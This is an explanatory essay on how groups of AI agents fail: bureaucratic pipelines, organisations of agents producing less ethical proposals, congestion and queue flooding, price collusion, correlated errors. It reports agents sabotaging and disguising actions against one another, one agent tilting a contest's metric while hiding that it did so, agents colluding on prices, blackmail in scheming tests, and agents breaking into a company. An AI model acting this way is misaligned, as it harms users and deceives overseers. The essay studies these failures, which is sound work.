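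The pipeline copied a corporate software department. McEntire added six safeguards against problems he expected, including endless arguments over trivial matters. The pipeline went through five planning stages and never wrote any code for the program.

In another of his pipeline runs, reviewers rejected code four times and raised 69 objections, none of which identified a verifiable error. One component was rejected, and its approval was forced 28 seconds later. Nine rounds of verification reported that zero out of zero tests had passed. These useless approvals occurred despite safeguards meant to prevent them.

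The single agent's result is usually described as "28 out of 28", which suggests much more evidence than there is. GEN reports 28 programming tasks, and CIO's *True multi-agent collaboration doesn’t work* (2026) reports 28 attempts. But in the interview McEntire describes one task and a scoring rubric, so 28 is probably the highest possible score. The comparison would then consist of four scores, perhaps from only one run each.

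McEntire also gives conflicting accounts of the pipeline's spending. In *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace*, he writes that it used its entire $50 budget on planning, but in the interview he says it spent $1.90 and denies that it exhausted the budget. If the lower figure is right, the pipeline got stuck with 96% of its budget left. A check for working code would have caught that failure, but a spending limit would not.

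The hierarchy's score is weak evidence about delegation because the coordinator refused to delegate, judging that dividing the work would make the pieces harder to fit together. The preprint's abstract also gives coordination overheads of 25.5% for three agents and 69.4% for 15, and these are identical for models of different ability. Real measurements would almost certainly vary a little, so these figures probably come from a formula.

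McEntire's results don't separate the effects of limited information from those of badly chosen incentives. He emphasises, including in CIO, that his agents had no careers or egos. But his system scored code on seven measurable proxies for quality, none of which tested whether the code worked, and it rewarded reviewers for finding objections. Even without any ambition of its own, a reviewer rewarded this way can behave like an official who needs to look busy.

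Engineers at other companies told CIO that they had seen similar failures. Nik Kale of Cisco pointed out that people can walk over to a colleague's desk and ask what an instruction meant, while agents "don't have hallway conversations." Downs would have recognised such conversations as a way around the official channels. Developers could give worker agents a similar option by letting them ask questions directly of whoever wrote the original request.

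### Better business, worse ethics

The strongest evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The AI organisations in the study met business goals better than single agents did, but departed further from the ethical standards that Anthropic trains its models to follow.

Ten of the 12 tasks were set in a consultancy. A client asked for a plan to raise profits or cut costs, in a situation based on a real case brought by a US regulator. Agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. For comparison, a single agent received the list of roles and imagined their discussion. Other AI models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and ethics.

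In the other two tasks, a project manager divided software work among coding agents, which had to approve one another's changes. One program recommended 50 news articles, and false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. Shen and colleagues could run these programs on new data and count false stories, missed cases and costs, so they didn't need models as judges.

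The table gives the difference between organisations and single agents after converting all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

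One client was a bank that wanted more profit from loans. Its most profitable customers included poor households and minority communities that paid late fees or kept refinancing. A single agent refused to target these groups and proposed a fairer business. Its proposal scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. An organisation of agents proposed finding low-income areas by postcode and keeping documents ready for the bank's legal defence. That proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

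Records of the runs suggest that dividing the task removed the ethical concern. All the agents had the same training in ethics, but many didn't see the part of the task to which it applied. An agent asked only for financial projections, for example, had little reason to consider who would pay the fees. Agents with broader roles did raise objections, but the others ignored them and later left them out of their emails.

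Reviewers didn't reliably raise the concern again. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that would maximise misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced system itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the difference. Reviewers often only ran the existing tests. Shen and colleagues think having a reviewer may even make each agent less careful, because each assumes that another agent is responsible.

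In another run, one agent wrote in its documentation that the aim was to reduce misinformation, while a second agent wrote code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. False articles made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. A moderator looking for articles to remove would want that order, so the second agent may have misunderstood its job rather than chosen views over truth.

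Single agents refused more requests, and a refusal got top marks for ethics, which might have created the gap. Shen and colleagues tested this by removing the refusals. On the original 1–7 scale, the gap in consultancy ethics for Opus 4.1 fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, so refusals accounted for only about a fifth of it. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them also found a large gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. However, the raters were not ethicists, and only one person judged each proposal.

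The business scores for the consultancy are less convincing. The grading instructions penalised proposals that switched to "a different, easier, or more generic or ethical problem", so a principled refusal lost business marks almost by definition. The software tasks don't have this weakness, and their business gains were much smaller.

With Opus 4.5, the ethical gap nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task but didn't shrink on news recommendations. Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 mostly didn't, because its single agents also scored low on ethics. Organisations running on GPT-5-mini did worse at business, partly because they couldn't format their emails correctly. All these models date from 2025, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown. Shen and colleagues mention experiments in which adding reviews failed to close the gap, but they report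 no results and leave remedies to future work.

### Did the designers build the bureaucracy?

Perhaps agents behave like office workers because developers give them office jobs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, call the result a "phantom bureaucracy". They cite ChatDev, a system whose agents have roles such as chief officer, programmer and art designer. If a user makes a vague request, the agent playing product manager may invent a detailed feature that nobody wanted. A human programmer might remember why the company rejected that idea last year, but the agent playing programmer has no such memory, so it builds the feature, and the agent playing tester confirms that it works.

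Wang and colleagues argue that job titles and departments suit the limits of human memory, while a model can take in far more text at once. Passing work between roles forces an agent to reduce what it knows to a short message. They accept that human-style roles help people understand a system and hold someone accountable for it, but see no reason for agents to use them among themselves. They would instead let agents see the whole program and coordinate through signals stored in it, as ants follow trails left by other ants. Their case is theoretical, and its main example is an imagined weather-monitoring system. In McEntire's small test, agents that coordinated through shared artifacts produced incompatible connections between every pair of services that had to work together, though that system lacked the signals Wang and colleagues propose.

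*Project Sid* (2024) reports that agents in Minecraft societies, the largest with more than 1,000 members, developed specialised roles without being assigned them. This pattern may come from the text about human societies that language models are trained on.

Limited context creates a need for layers, whatever they are called. *Agentic Systems*, a chapter from a course at the University of California, Santa Barbara, treats dividing work among subagents as a response to the limit on how much one model can attend to. Suppose a planner has 100,000 tokens of context for reports and each report takes 2,000. It can read 50 reports. Two layers of delegation then reach at most 2,500 workers, so a group of 10,000 needs three. With 500,000 tokens, the planner could read 250 reports, and two layers could reach 62,500 workers. By Williamson's arithmetic, removing the third layer raises the share of intent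 that survives from 73% to 81%.

This reply supports having layers of summaries, but not job titles or sign-offs. Cursor dropped its integrator but kept its tree of planners, and Anthropic's "CEO" prompt made little difference to its groups of game-building agents.

Shen and colleagues found something similar when they varied the structure of the consultancy. Across 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, hierarchies scored slightly lower on both business and ethics, but structure made little difference overall. Flat groups also divide tasks, so removing the managers doesn't guarantee that each agent will see the relevant constraints. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls agent groups only a "partial organisational analogue" of human ones. For the ticket program, the useful part of the analogy is that a planner should send the railway's refund and safety rules to every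 worker whose code could break them, even if the worker's assignment seems unrelated.

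## How do locally sensible choices add up to a bad outcome?

Even if every worker on the ticket program knows the railway's rules and does its own assignment well, the group can still end up worse off. This happens when the choice that suits one agent slows the others down or spoils their work. Road traffic is the classic example, and researchers have had language models play a game based on it.

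### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, adapted an experiment earlier run with people. Eighteen GPT-4o agents had to travel from the same start to the same destination by an upper or a lower route. Each route has a narrow road, where an agent loses 10 points for every agent on it, and a wide road, where it always loses 210. If nine agents take each route, each loses 90 + 210 = 300 points. An agent that switched would be the tenth on the other route and lose 310. This even split is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice.

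A second version of the game adds a free bridge between the routes, so that an agent can use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The first agent to cross the bridge loses 90 + 100 = 190 points instead of 300. But that agent adds to the traffic on the lower route's narrow road, so the nine agents already there each lose 10 more points. Their extra loss is an externality, meaning a loss that a choice imposes on others and not on the one choosing.

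The table assumes that the agents not on the bridge split evenly between the old routes.

| Agents on the bridge | Cost by the bridge | Cost by an old route | Total for all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 for the first to try it | 300 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 200 | 310 | 5,360 |
| 4 | 220 | 320 | 5,360 |
| 10 | 280 | 350 | 5,600 |
| 18 | 360 | 390 for the first to go back | 6,480 |

In every row, an agent loses fewer points by taking the bridge, so each agent does best to use it. Once all 18 do, each loses 60 more points than before the bridge existed, and no agent can reduce its loss by going back alone. This is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968. According to *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), the paradox is not rare, and researchers have observed it in New York, Boston and Seoul.

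A little use of the bridge would reduce the group's total loss. The tenth agent on a narrow road loses 100 points and makes the other nine lose 90 between them, so it adds 190 to the total, compared with 210 on a wide road. The twelfth loses 120 and makes the others lose 110, which adds 230. If agents counted the losses they cause others as well as their own, ten or eleven would use each narrow road, and the total would be as low as possible. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) sets out a general version of this result, which is one reason economists like to charge road users for the delays they cause.

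The price of anarchy measures how much the group loses by dividing the total delay in the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total. Here it is 6,480 / 5,360, or about 1.21. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it can't exceed 4/3 if delays rise in a straight line with traffic and each traveller is a negligible part of that traffic. With a finite number of agents, each of which adds noticeably to the delay, the limit is 2.5. If delays can rise more steeply, there is no limit. That case matters for agents because a shared test machine often responds quickly until it is nearly full and then slows down abruptly.

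These ceilings describe the worst possible network, and ordinary ones may do much better. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) cites a related result for games in which agents share out resources. In the very worst of those games, agents are indifferent between their equilibrium choices and the ones they would make in the best outcome, so a small incentive might be enough to make them switch. In the game with 18 agents, though, the incentive would have to be worth more than 30 points.

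In equilibrium, all 18 agents cross the bridge. The people in the original experiment came fairly close, averaging 14.8 crossings per round over 40 rounds. For GPT-4o, the average ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending on how Goodyear and colleagues presented the earlier rounds. It was highest when each agent got a short summary of its own past choices and how much it had lost by not taking the best route. Better feedback generally left the agents worse off, because more of them learned to use the bridge.

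### Flooding a shared queue

Anthropic's job-queue experiment has a similar structure. Suppose ten agents share a machine that accepts one job a minute, taking the first request that arrives once there is room. If each agent sends one request a minute, each gets about a tenth of the slots. If one agent then sets up a program that sends 30 requests a second, it makes 1,800 of the 1,809 requests each minute and gets nearly every slot.

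The other nine can win back their share only by doing the same. Once all ten do this, each gets a tenth of the places again, but the machine receives 18,000 requests a minute instead of ten and still accepts only one job. If agents can't send more than 30 requests a second, this is an equilibrium, because an agent that slowed down would lose places to the others. If answering requests takes up capacity that the jobs need, the machine will also complete fewer jobs.

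The agents in the real experiment polled at this rate too. At that rate, a single program would need about 22 hours to make the 2.4 million requests recorded in the run where the machine accepted only 117 jobs. Anthropic says the flooding happened when the agents had no other way to coordinate, and suggests giving them a forum to agree on rules. An agreement to ask less often would be fragile, though, because any agent could get more jobs through by breaking it. Anthropic accepts that the forum's success would depend on how developers prompt the agents and how readily the model cooperates. It doesn't say how many jobs the machine could have accepted with fewer requests, so we can't calculate the price of anarchy for that run.

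### When agents cooperate against the customer

Agents could stop the flooding by cooperating, but cooperation can also cause failures. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) cites a classification by Hammond and colleagues that lists collusion, conflict and failure to coordinate among the main ways groups of agents fail.

Anthropic tested for collusion by putting three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, where sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. If the game lasted only one round, the sellers should undercut one another until the price was close to the wholesale price.

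Over many rounds, a seller can earn more by not undercutting its rivals. Suppose four sellers pay 10 for a product, charge 14 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns 25 × 4 = 100 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all the customers and earns 399 that round, but if the others then drop their prices to 10, it earns nothing after that. Keeping its price at 14 would have earned it 400 over four rounds.

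When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Fierce competition also drives sellers to the same price, close to what they pay for the product, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above the wholesale price its agents stayed. Its interpretation is still plausible. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* describes a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple trial-and-error learning programs set prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating. So if a developer lets agents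 bid for pieces of the ticket program, the bids could stay high however many agents take part.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In another experiment, Anthropic studied conflict between agents. Three agents running on the same model shared one copy of a Python program, and each had orders to rewrite its server side in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

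All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, tried to shut one another out and sometimes disguised what they were doing. This made some sense for each agent, because it had a job to finish and something kept undoing its work.

How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents agreed to, though in some of these, one agent had first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut the others out or never ended, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

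A truce also doesn't mean that the users got a good result. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent that had to use Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be "metric shopping". The other two lost and gave up what their users had asked for, though no user had agreed to the contest. In many of the other truces, the agents cleaned up after themselves and asked a person to intervene. This was better, because the agents couldn't tell from their orders whose should win.

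Cursor's planners, which kept reversing each other's edits, had a milder form of the same problem. In both cases, an agent could follow its instructions perfectly and still have all its work wasted, because someone else had already set incompatible goals.

### What a planner can't see

The agents in these experiments affected one another as equals. Delegation creates a different problem, which economists have studied since the 1970s. A principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, to act for them. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) names two difficulties: the two don't want the same things, and the principal can measure the agent's performance only imperfectly. On the ticket program, the planner is the principal, and the worker, an AI agent, is also an agent in the economists' sense.

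The agent knows some facts that the principal doesn't, which are called hidden information. A worker may know that its refund code has never handled a sale in two currencies but report only that the code is ready. In the used-car market, sellers know which cars are faulty and buyers don't, so buyers offer less for every car, which can lead owners of good cars to stop selling. Economists call this adverse selection.

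Hidden action, or moral hazard, is about what the agent does after it takes the job. If the planner sees only that all the tests passed, it can't tell whether the worker fixed the code or made the tests easier.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a gold mine to illustrate the usual remedy, which is to pay for results. The mine's owner can't see how hard a miner works. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds, and the mine brings in $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 otherwise. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold is enough to make hard work worthwhile without the owner having to watch the miner, and it raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

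A planner can also check one worker's report against another's, though this depends on how well the model handles contradictions. Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could work out which scout was lying. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

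### Rewarding the part that is easy to count

Paying for results works in the gold mine because gold is all the owner wants. Most jobs have several parts, and the principal can measure only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that rewarding a measured part draws effort away from the others. In an example from VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores spends more time preparing pupils for the test and less on whatever the test leaves out.

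A stronger bonus makes this worse, so the best contract may be a plain salary. Another option is to split the job, so one teacher works for a bonus on mathematics scores and another earns a salary for the rest. According to MIT Sloan, Holmström advises using weak incentives or none where a task is hard to measure. That works only if people do a reasonable job without a bonus, as most teachers do.

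Developers judge agents by proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal. Suppose the developer of the ticket program scores workers by the number of tasks they close. A worker with 10 million tokens can close 100 tasks at 100,000 tokens each, or spend another 100,000 testing each one thoroughly and close 50. Hidden faults remain in 30 of the 100 tasks, but in only one of the 50 that were thoroughly tested. Another agent later has to spend 500,000 tokens repairing each fault.

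| | Without extra testing | With extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks closed (the score) | 100 | 50 |
| Tokens used by the worker | 10 million | 10 million |
| Tokens used later for repairs | 15 million | 0.5 million |
| Total tokens per task | 250,000 | 210,000 |

The careless worker looks twice as productive, but each of its tasks takes 19% more tokens once repairs are included. The repairs are an externality because they count against another agent's budget. Counting them against the budget of the worker that made them necessary would correct the score, but only if the developer could trace each fault to the worker responsible.

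If every agent were judged by the finished program, the score would count the faults, but an agent could coast on the others' work, and the developer would have to find out who had contributed what. Narrow scores cause problems too, as McEntire's did when they rewarded reviewers for raising objections.

Agents may also take an interest in the scoring itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how their test was scored, according to an inquiry by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

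### Does any of this need selfish agents?

Rauba and colleagues want researchers to apply the whole of principal-agent theory to teams of language models. One of their two premises is that workers always know things the planner doesn't. The planner's context is limited, and there would be little point in delegating if it had to read everything its workers read. Nobody can read a worker's reasoning from the model's parameters either, and the explanation a worker gives may not match how it reached its answer.

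The other premise is that agents' goals may differ from the principal's. The paper relies on tests of scheming, in which models secretly pursue goals that conflict with those of the people they work for. In one set of simulations, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The paper argues that the existing categories of hidden action and hidden information already cover such behaviour. An agent that secretly works against its principal now is taking hidden action, while one that behaves well until it is trusted enough to do as it likes is hiding information about what kind of agent it is.

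The first premise is much better supported. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, ethical objections got lost between one agent and the next, and no agent had to scheme for this to happen. The scheming tests are designed to create a conflict, and most of them concern a model that deceives people. Rauba and colleagues extend the idea to workers that deceive a planner, but they describe this part as forward-looking.

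A sceptic can object that a prompted model has no stable self-interest for the theory to apply to. It has no use for $100 and doesn't get tired, and a change of wording can change its apparent preferences. The bridge game supports this objection. With the same model, rules and costs, the number of agents on the bridge varied almost fourfold depending on how the history was presented. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) adds that agents steered only by prompts struggle to reach stable outcomes, especially where the best strategy is to choose at random.

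Groups of agents don't always have this difficulty. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between two routes to work for 20 simulated days. They all took the same route on the first day, but soon spread out until both routes took equally long, and then stopped switching. The agents were designed with a memory of past journeys and a reluctance to change, which probably helped.

Rauba and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that real decision-makers aren't rational. They say that rationality is a useful simplification, and that it fits language models better than people because developers train models to optimise an objective. But an agent may not pursue that training objective in a particular run, and the bridge game shows that behaviour can depart far from the prediction even when the costs are in the prompt.

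But many of the results don't require self-interest. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a version of Braess's paradox made of springs and string, in which cutting a taut string makes the hanging weight rise. They also note that the traffic equilibrium arises when network software sends each message along the quickest path. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) assumes that the designer chooses each agent's objective. Even the best objectives have limits if agents lack information about one another. In one example with four agents, two of which are cut off from the normal flow of information, the designer can guarantee only half of the best possible result.

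The table applies this test to the problems above.

| Problem | What it requires | Is an assigned objective enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Braess's paradox, flooded queue | Each agent pursues its own target and ignores delays to others | Yes |
| Collusion on prices | Each agent seeks its own profit over many rounds | Yes |
| Conflict between agents | Orders that can't all be carried out | Yes |
| Neglect of unmeasured work | A score that influences what agents do | Yes |
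| Flattering reports | A score that depends on the report | Yes |
| Good behaviour now to gain freedom later | A goal that outlasts the current assignment | No |

Unmeasured work can suffer even when agents don't know their scores. If 100 agents write refund code and the developer keeps the version that passes the most tests, that version may just happen to suit the tests, even though no agent tried to tailor its code to them.

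The objection is therefore a weak reason to ignore these problems, but it does count against some of the remedies. The miner's bonus works because the miner wants money, and a good reputation restrains only an agent that remembers it and has some use for it later. A limit on the number of requests works without any such motive, because the machine can reject any further requests.

The incompatible orders in the experiment made a conflict likely, but how it ended depended on habits the models had learned in training. Every model got the same instructions, yet Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and the older models rarely did.

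## Why do copies of the same model fail together?

Every copy of a model has the same tendencies from training, including the bad ones. Suppose an agent writes refund code for a railway and forgets that a yearly pass can start on 29 February. If one copy of the same model writes the tests and another reviews the code, both may forget it too and let the mistake through. Their errors are correlated, meaning that when one copy is wrong, the others are more likely than usual to be wrong too.

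### How many opinions is a group worth?

Suppose n agents each judge whether a change to the ticket program is safe, and each is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, the share of agents that are right has a variance of p(1−p)/n, so it settles near p as the group grows. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance when the agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ:

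p(1−p)/n × (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the agents' errors are independent and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. Each agent adds its own variance to the total, and each pair adds an amount proportional to ρ. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents, so if ρ is above 0, the pairs account for nearly all the variance in a large group.

The effective number of opinions is the number of independent agents that would have the same variance:

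n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, ten agents count as 2.7 independent opinions, and 1,000 agents as about 3.3. Adding more agents never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 3.33 here.

This calculation assumes that every pair of agents has the same correlation. If pairs differ, the average correlation gives the right variance for the whole group but can be badly wrong for part of it. Suppose there are 100 copies each of ten models, with a correlation of 0.9 between copies of the same model and none between different models. The average correlation is about 0.09, so the 1,000 agents count as about 11 opinions. Applying that average to any ten of these agents gives 5.5 opinions, but the actual number ranges from 1.1 for ten copies of one model to ten for one copy of each model.

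The effective number also doesn't determine how often a majority vote is wrong. Suppose 1,000 agents are each wrong on 20% of questions, again with ρ = 0.3, so they count as 3.3 opinions. If the agents all reason identically on 30% of the questions and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong on about 6% of questions. The same error rate and correlation can also arise if about 45% of the questions are hard, each agent independently has a 44% chance of getting a hard one wrong, and no agent gets an easy one wrong. The majority is then almost always right, because even on a hard question only about 44% of the agents are wrong.

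### Different models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of ρ come from judges, which are models that grade or label text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. A second method, which doesn't assume equal correlations between pairs of models, gave almost the same figure.

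The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Five judges provided 90% of the panel's effective number of independent votes. If each review of a change to the ticket program uses 20,000 tokens, reviewers six to nine would use 80,000 tokens to add about a fifth of an independent vote.

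Kohli estimates that panels of ten people count as four to six independent judges. This comparison favors people because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so a mistake that most people make wouldn't count as an error.

More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. On average they were right 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. More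 accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because accurate models that all gave the right answer would all be marked wrong.

Models from the same family usually have even more in common. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check labels for online shops, and together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. At a correlation of 0.53, adding more judges from the same family could never provide the equivalent of more than 1.9 independent judges.

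These judges answered short questions separately. Agents on a long job read different files and messages, so their errors may be less correlated, but they also have more chances to copy one another's mistakes.

### From identical choices to waste and sudden failure

Anthropic calls its agents "low variance" because they often do the same thing where people would do many different things. It reports that 18 of 30 agents picked the same branch name. It also reports that in a writers' workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

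A repeated title is harmless, but making the same choices wastes compute when agents search for a solution. Suppose there are 50 promising ways to speed up the ticket program's seat search, and each of 100 agents picks one at random. On average, they would try about 43 of them. If 60 of the agents instead chose between the same two favourites, much as over half of Anthropic's agents chose ray tracers or compilers, the group would try only about 29. Variety helps in a search like this, even if some of the extra attempts look unpromising.

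Acting alike is more dangerous when agents share a resource with limited capacity. Suppose the 100 agents share a test machine with room for ten at a time, and each needs it 5% of the time. If they need it at unrelated moments, more than ten will want it at once only about 1% of the time. But if they all run their tests as soon as a new version of the program appears, 100 requests arrive together and 90 agents have to wait. Average demand is the same in both cases, so a developer who watches only the average won't predict the problem. Anthropic's job queue also flooded because each agent gained by asking more often than the others.

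Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate. The agents could talk to one another, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total reward. When all the agents share a bad strategy, none of them acts differently and limits the damage. Their similarity would have helped if they had all kept cooperating, as it may have helped the Mythos 5 agents that nearly always reached a truce.

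### Believing a colleague who disagrees

Agents can also fail together because they know the same facts. Suppose four agents are choosing between two payment companies, A and B. All four know three points in favour of A and one in favour of B, and each also knows a different second point in favour of B. Every agent sees A ahead by three points to two, so all four choose A in the first vote. If they pooled what they knew, B would win by five points to three.

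Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic used one in the test where groups of four agents usually chose wrongly unless they ran on Claude Mythos 5. The models could weigh the evidence well enough when one agent had all of it. For a group to succeed, an agent had to recognise that its private fact mattered, and the others had to take that fact seriously when it contradicted what they all believed.

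In Anthropic's test with a lying scout, the agent had to do the opposite and stop believing one of its sources. Making agents more trusting would help them accept a colleague's hidden fact but also make them easier to deceive, and making them more suspicious would do the reverse. If the agents are all copies of one model, either change would affect every agent at once.

Agents therefore need to judge when to trust each other, and the two tests involve different kinds of disagreement that could help them do so. A liar eventually contradicts something another scout has seen, while an agent with a hidden fact contradicts only the group's conclusion, since nobody else has seen the fact. Agents could check the first kind of disagreement against other reports and ask for evidence in the second. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so better judgement on one needn't mean worse judgement on the other.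 Anthropic also points to human institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

### When a larger group splits into camps

In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), agents had to identify a hidden national flag from a list of 28 countries. Each agent saw about a sixteenth of the flag. The agents then talked in pairs, where one named a country and gave a reason, and the other remembered up to eight such messages. Among groups of 4 to 128 GPT-4o agents, groups of 16 had the highest average share of agents that ended with the right country.

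The table shows how the runs ended. It gives ranges because "consensus" and "split" can be defined in different ways. The remaining runs had no clear camps.

| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split between rival answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

Larger groups split because they contain more misleading evidence as well as more good evidence. Suppose 10% of the pieces of evidence point clearly to the true country and 2% point clearly to a rival. In a group of four agents, the chance that at least one has a piece pointing to the true country is 34%, and the chance for the rival is 8%. With 16 agents, these chances rise to 81% and 28%. With 128, the group almost certainly has a piece pointing to the true country, and the chance for the rival is 92%. Agents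 with clear evidence rarely change their minds, so each camp keeps winning over agents whose own evidence is ambiguous.

This explains the splits better than it explains the fall in average accuracy. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, more evidence alone doesn't produce a peak. A peak appears only when they use the measured mix of evidence from each run, and then it comes at 32 agents instead of 16. The data are also fairly thin. Each group size had about 38 runs, so the drop in correct consensus between 16 and 128 agents is only around five runs. The shift from wrong consensus to splits is much clearer.

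NTT Research ran the study with Harvard. In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an article for NTT Research, Shaw warns companies that extra agents can cost more and deliver less. Shaw also acknowledges that the peak at 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating. A split can be preferable to a wrong consensus. If half of the reviewers say a payment change is unsafe, the developer knows to look at it, but if all of them wrongly approve it, the developer gets no warning. Pavlova and Tanaka similarly argue that a divided group still contains the right answer.

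### Sharing facts without combining them

Agents can exchange everything they need and still get the answer wrong. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks among groups of 2 to 100 agents and ran 1,620 experiments. The easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, only required agents to combine partial results. The hardest, such as sorting a list spread across the whole group, could require every agent's data to reach every other agent.

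The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%. Liu and colleagues also tested single agents that received all the data a group would have split, an amount that grew with the size of the group. On the easiest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with two agents' worth of data succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 82% for a group of two. On the hardest tasks, the single agent succeeded 26.7% of the time with 50 agents' worth of data, while the group of 50 never succeeded. Splitting the data didn't overcome the limits of one agent's context and added a second problem.

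The agents often found a sensible pattern of communication without help. On one easy task, nearly all of them sent their results to the same agent. The most common failure was answering too soon. One agent submitted 208 after contacting 28 of 100 agents, when the right answer was 114. Others had all the data but made a mistake in the final calculation. On the hardest tasks, groups with a leader did worse, because the leader had more data than it could handle.

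If a model can't tell when it has enough information, its copies will probably all tend to answer too soon. But they don't always fail in the same way. One group of 100 submitted 12 different answers. Every agent in a run used the same model, so the experiments can't show whether a mixed group would have done better.

### Does mixing models help?

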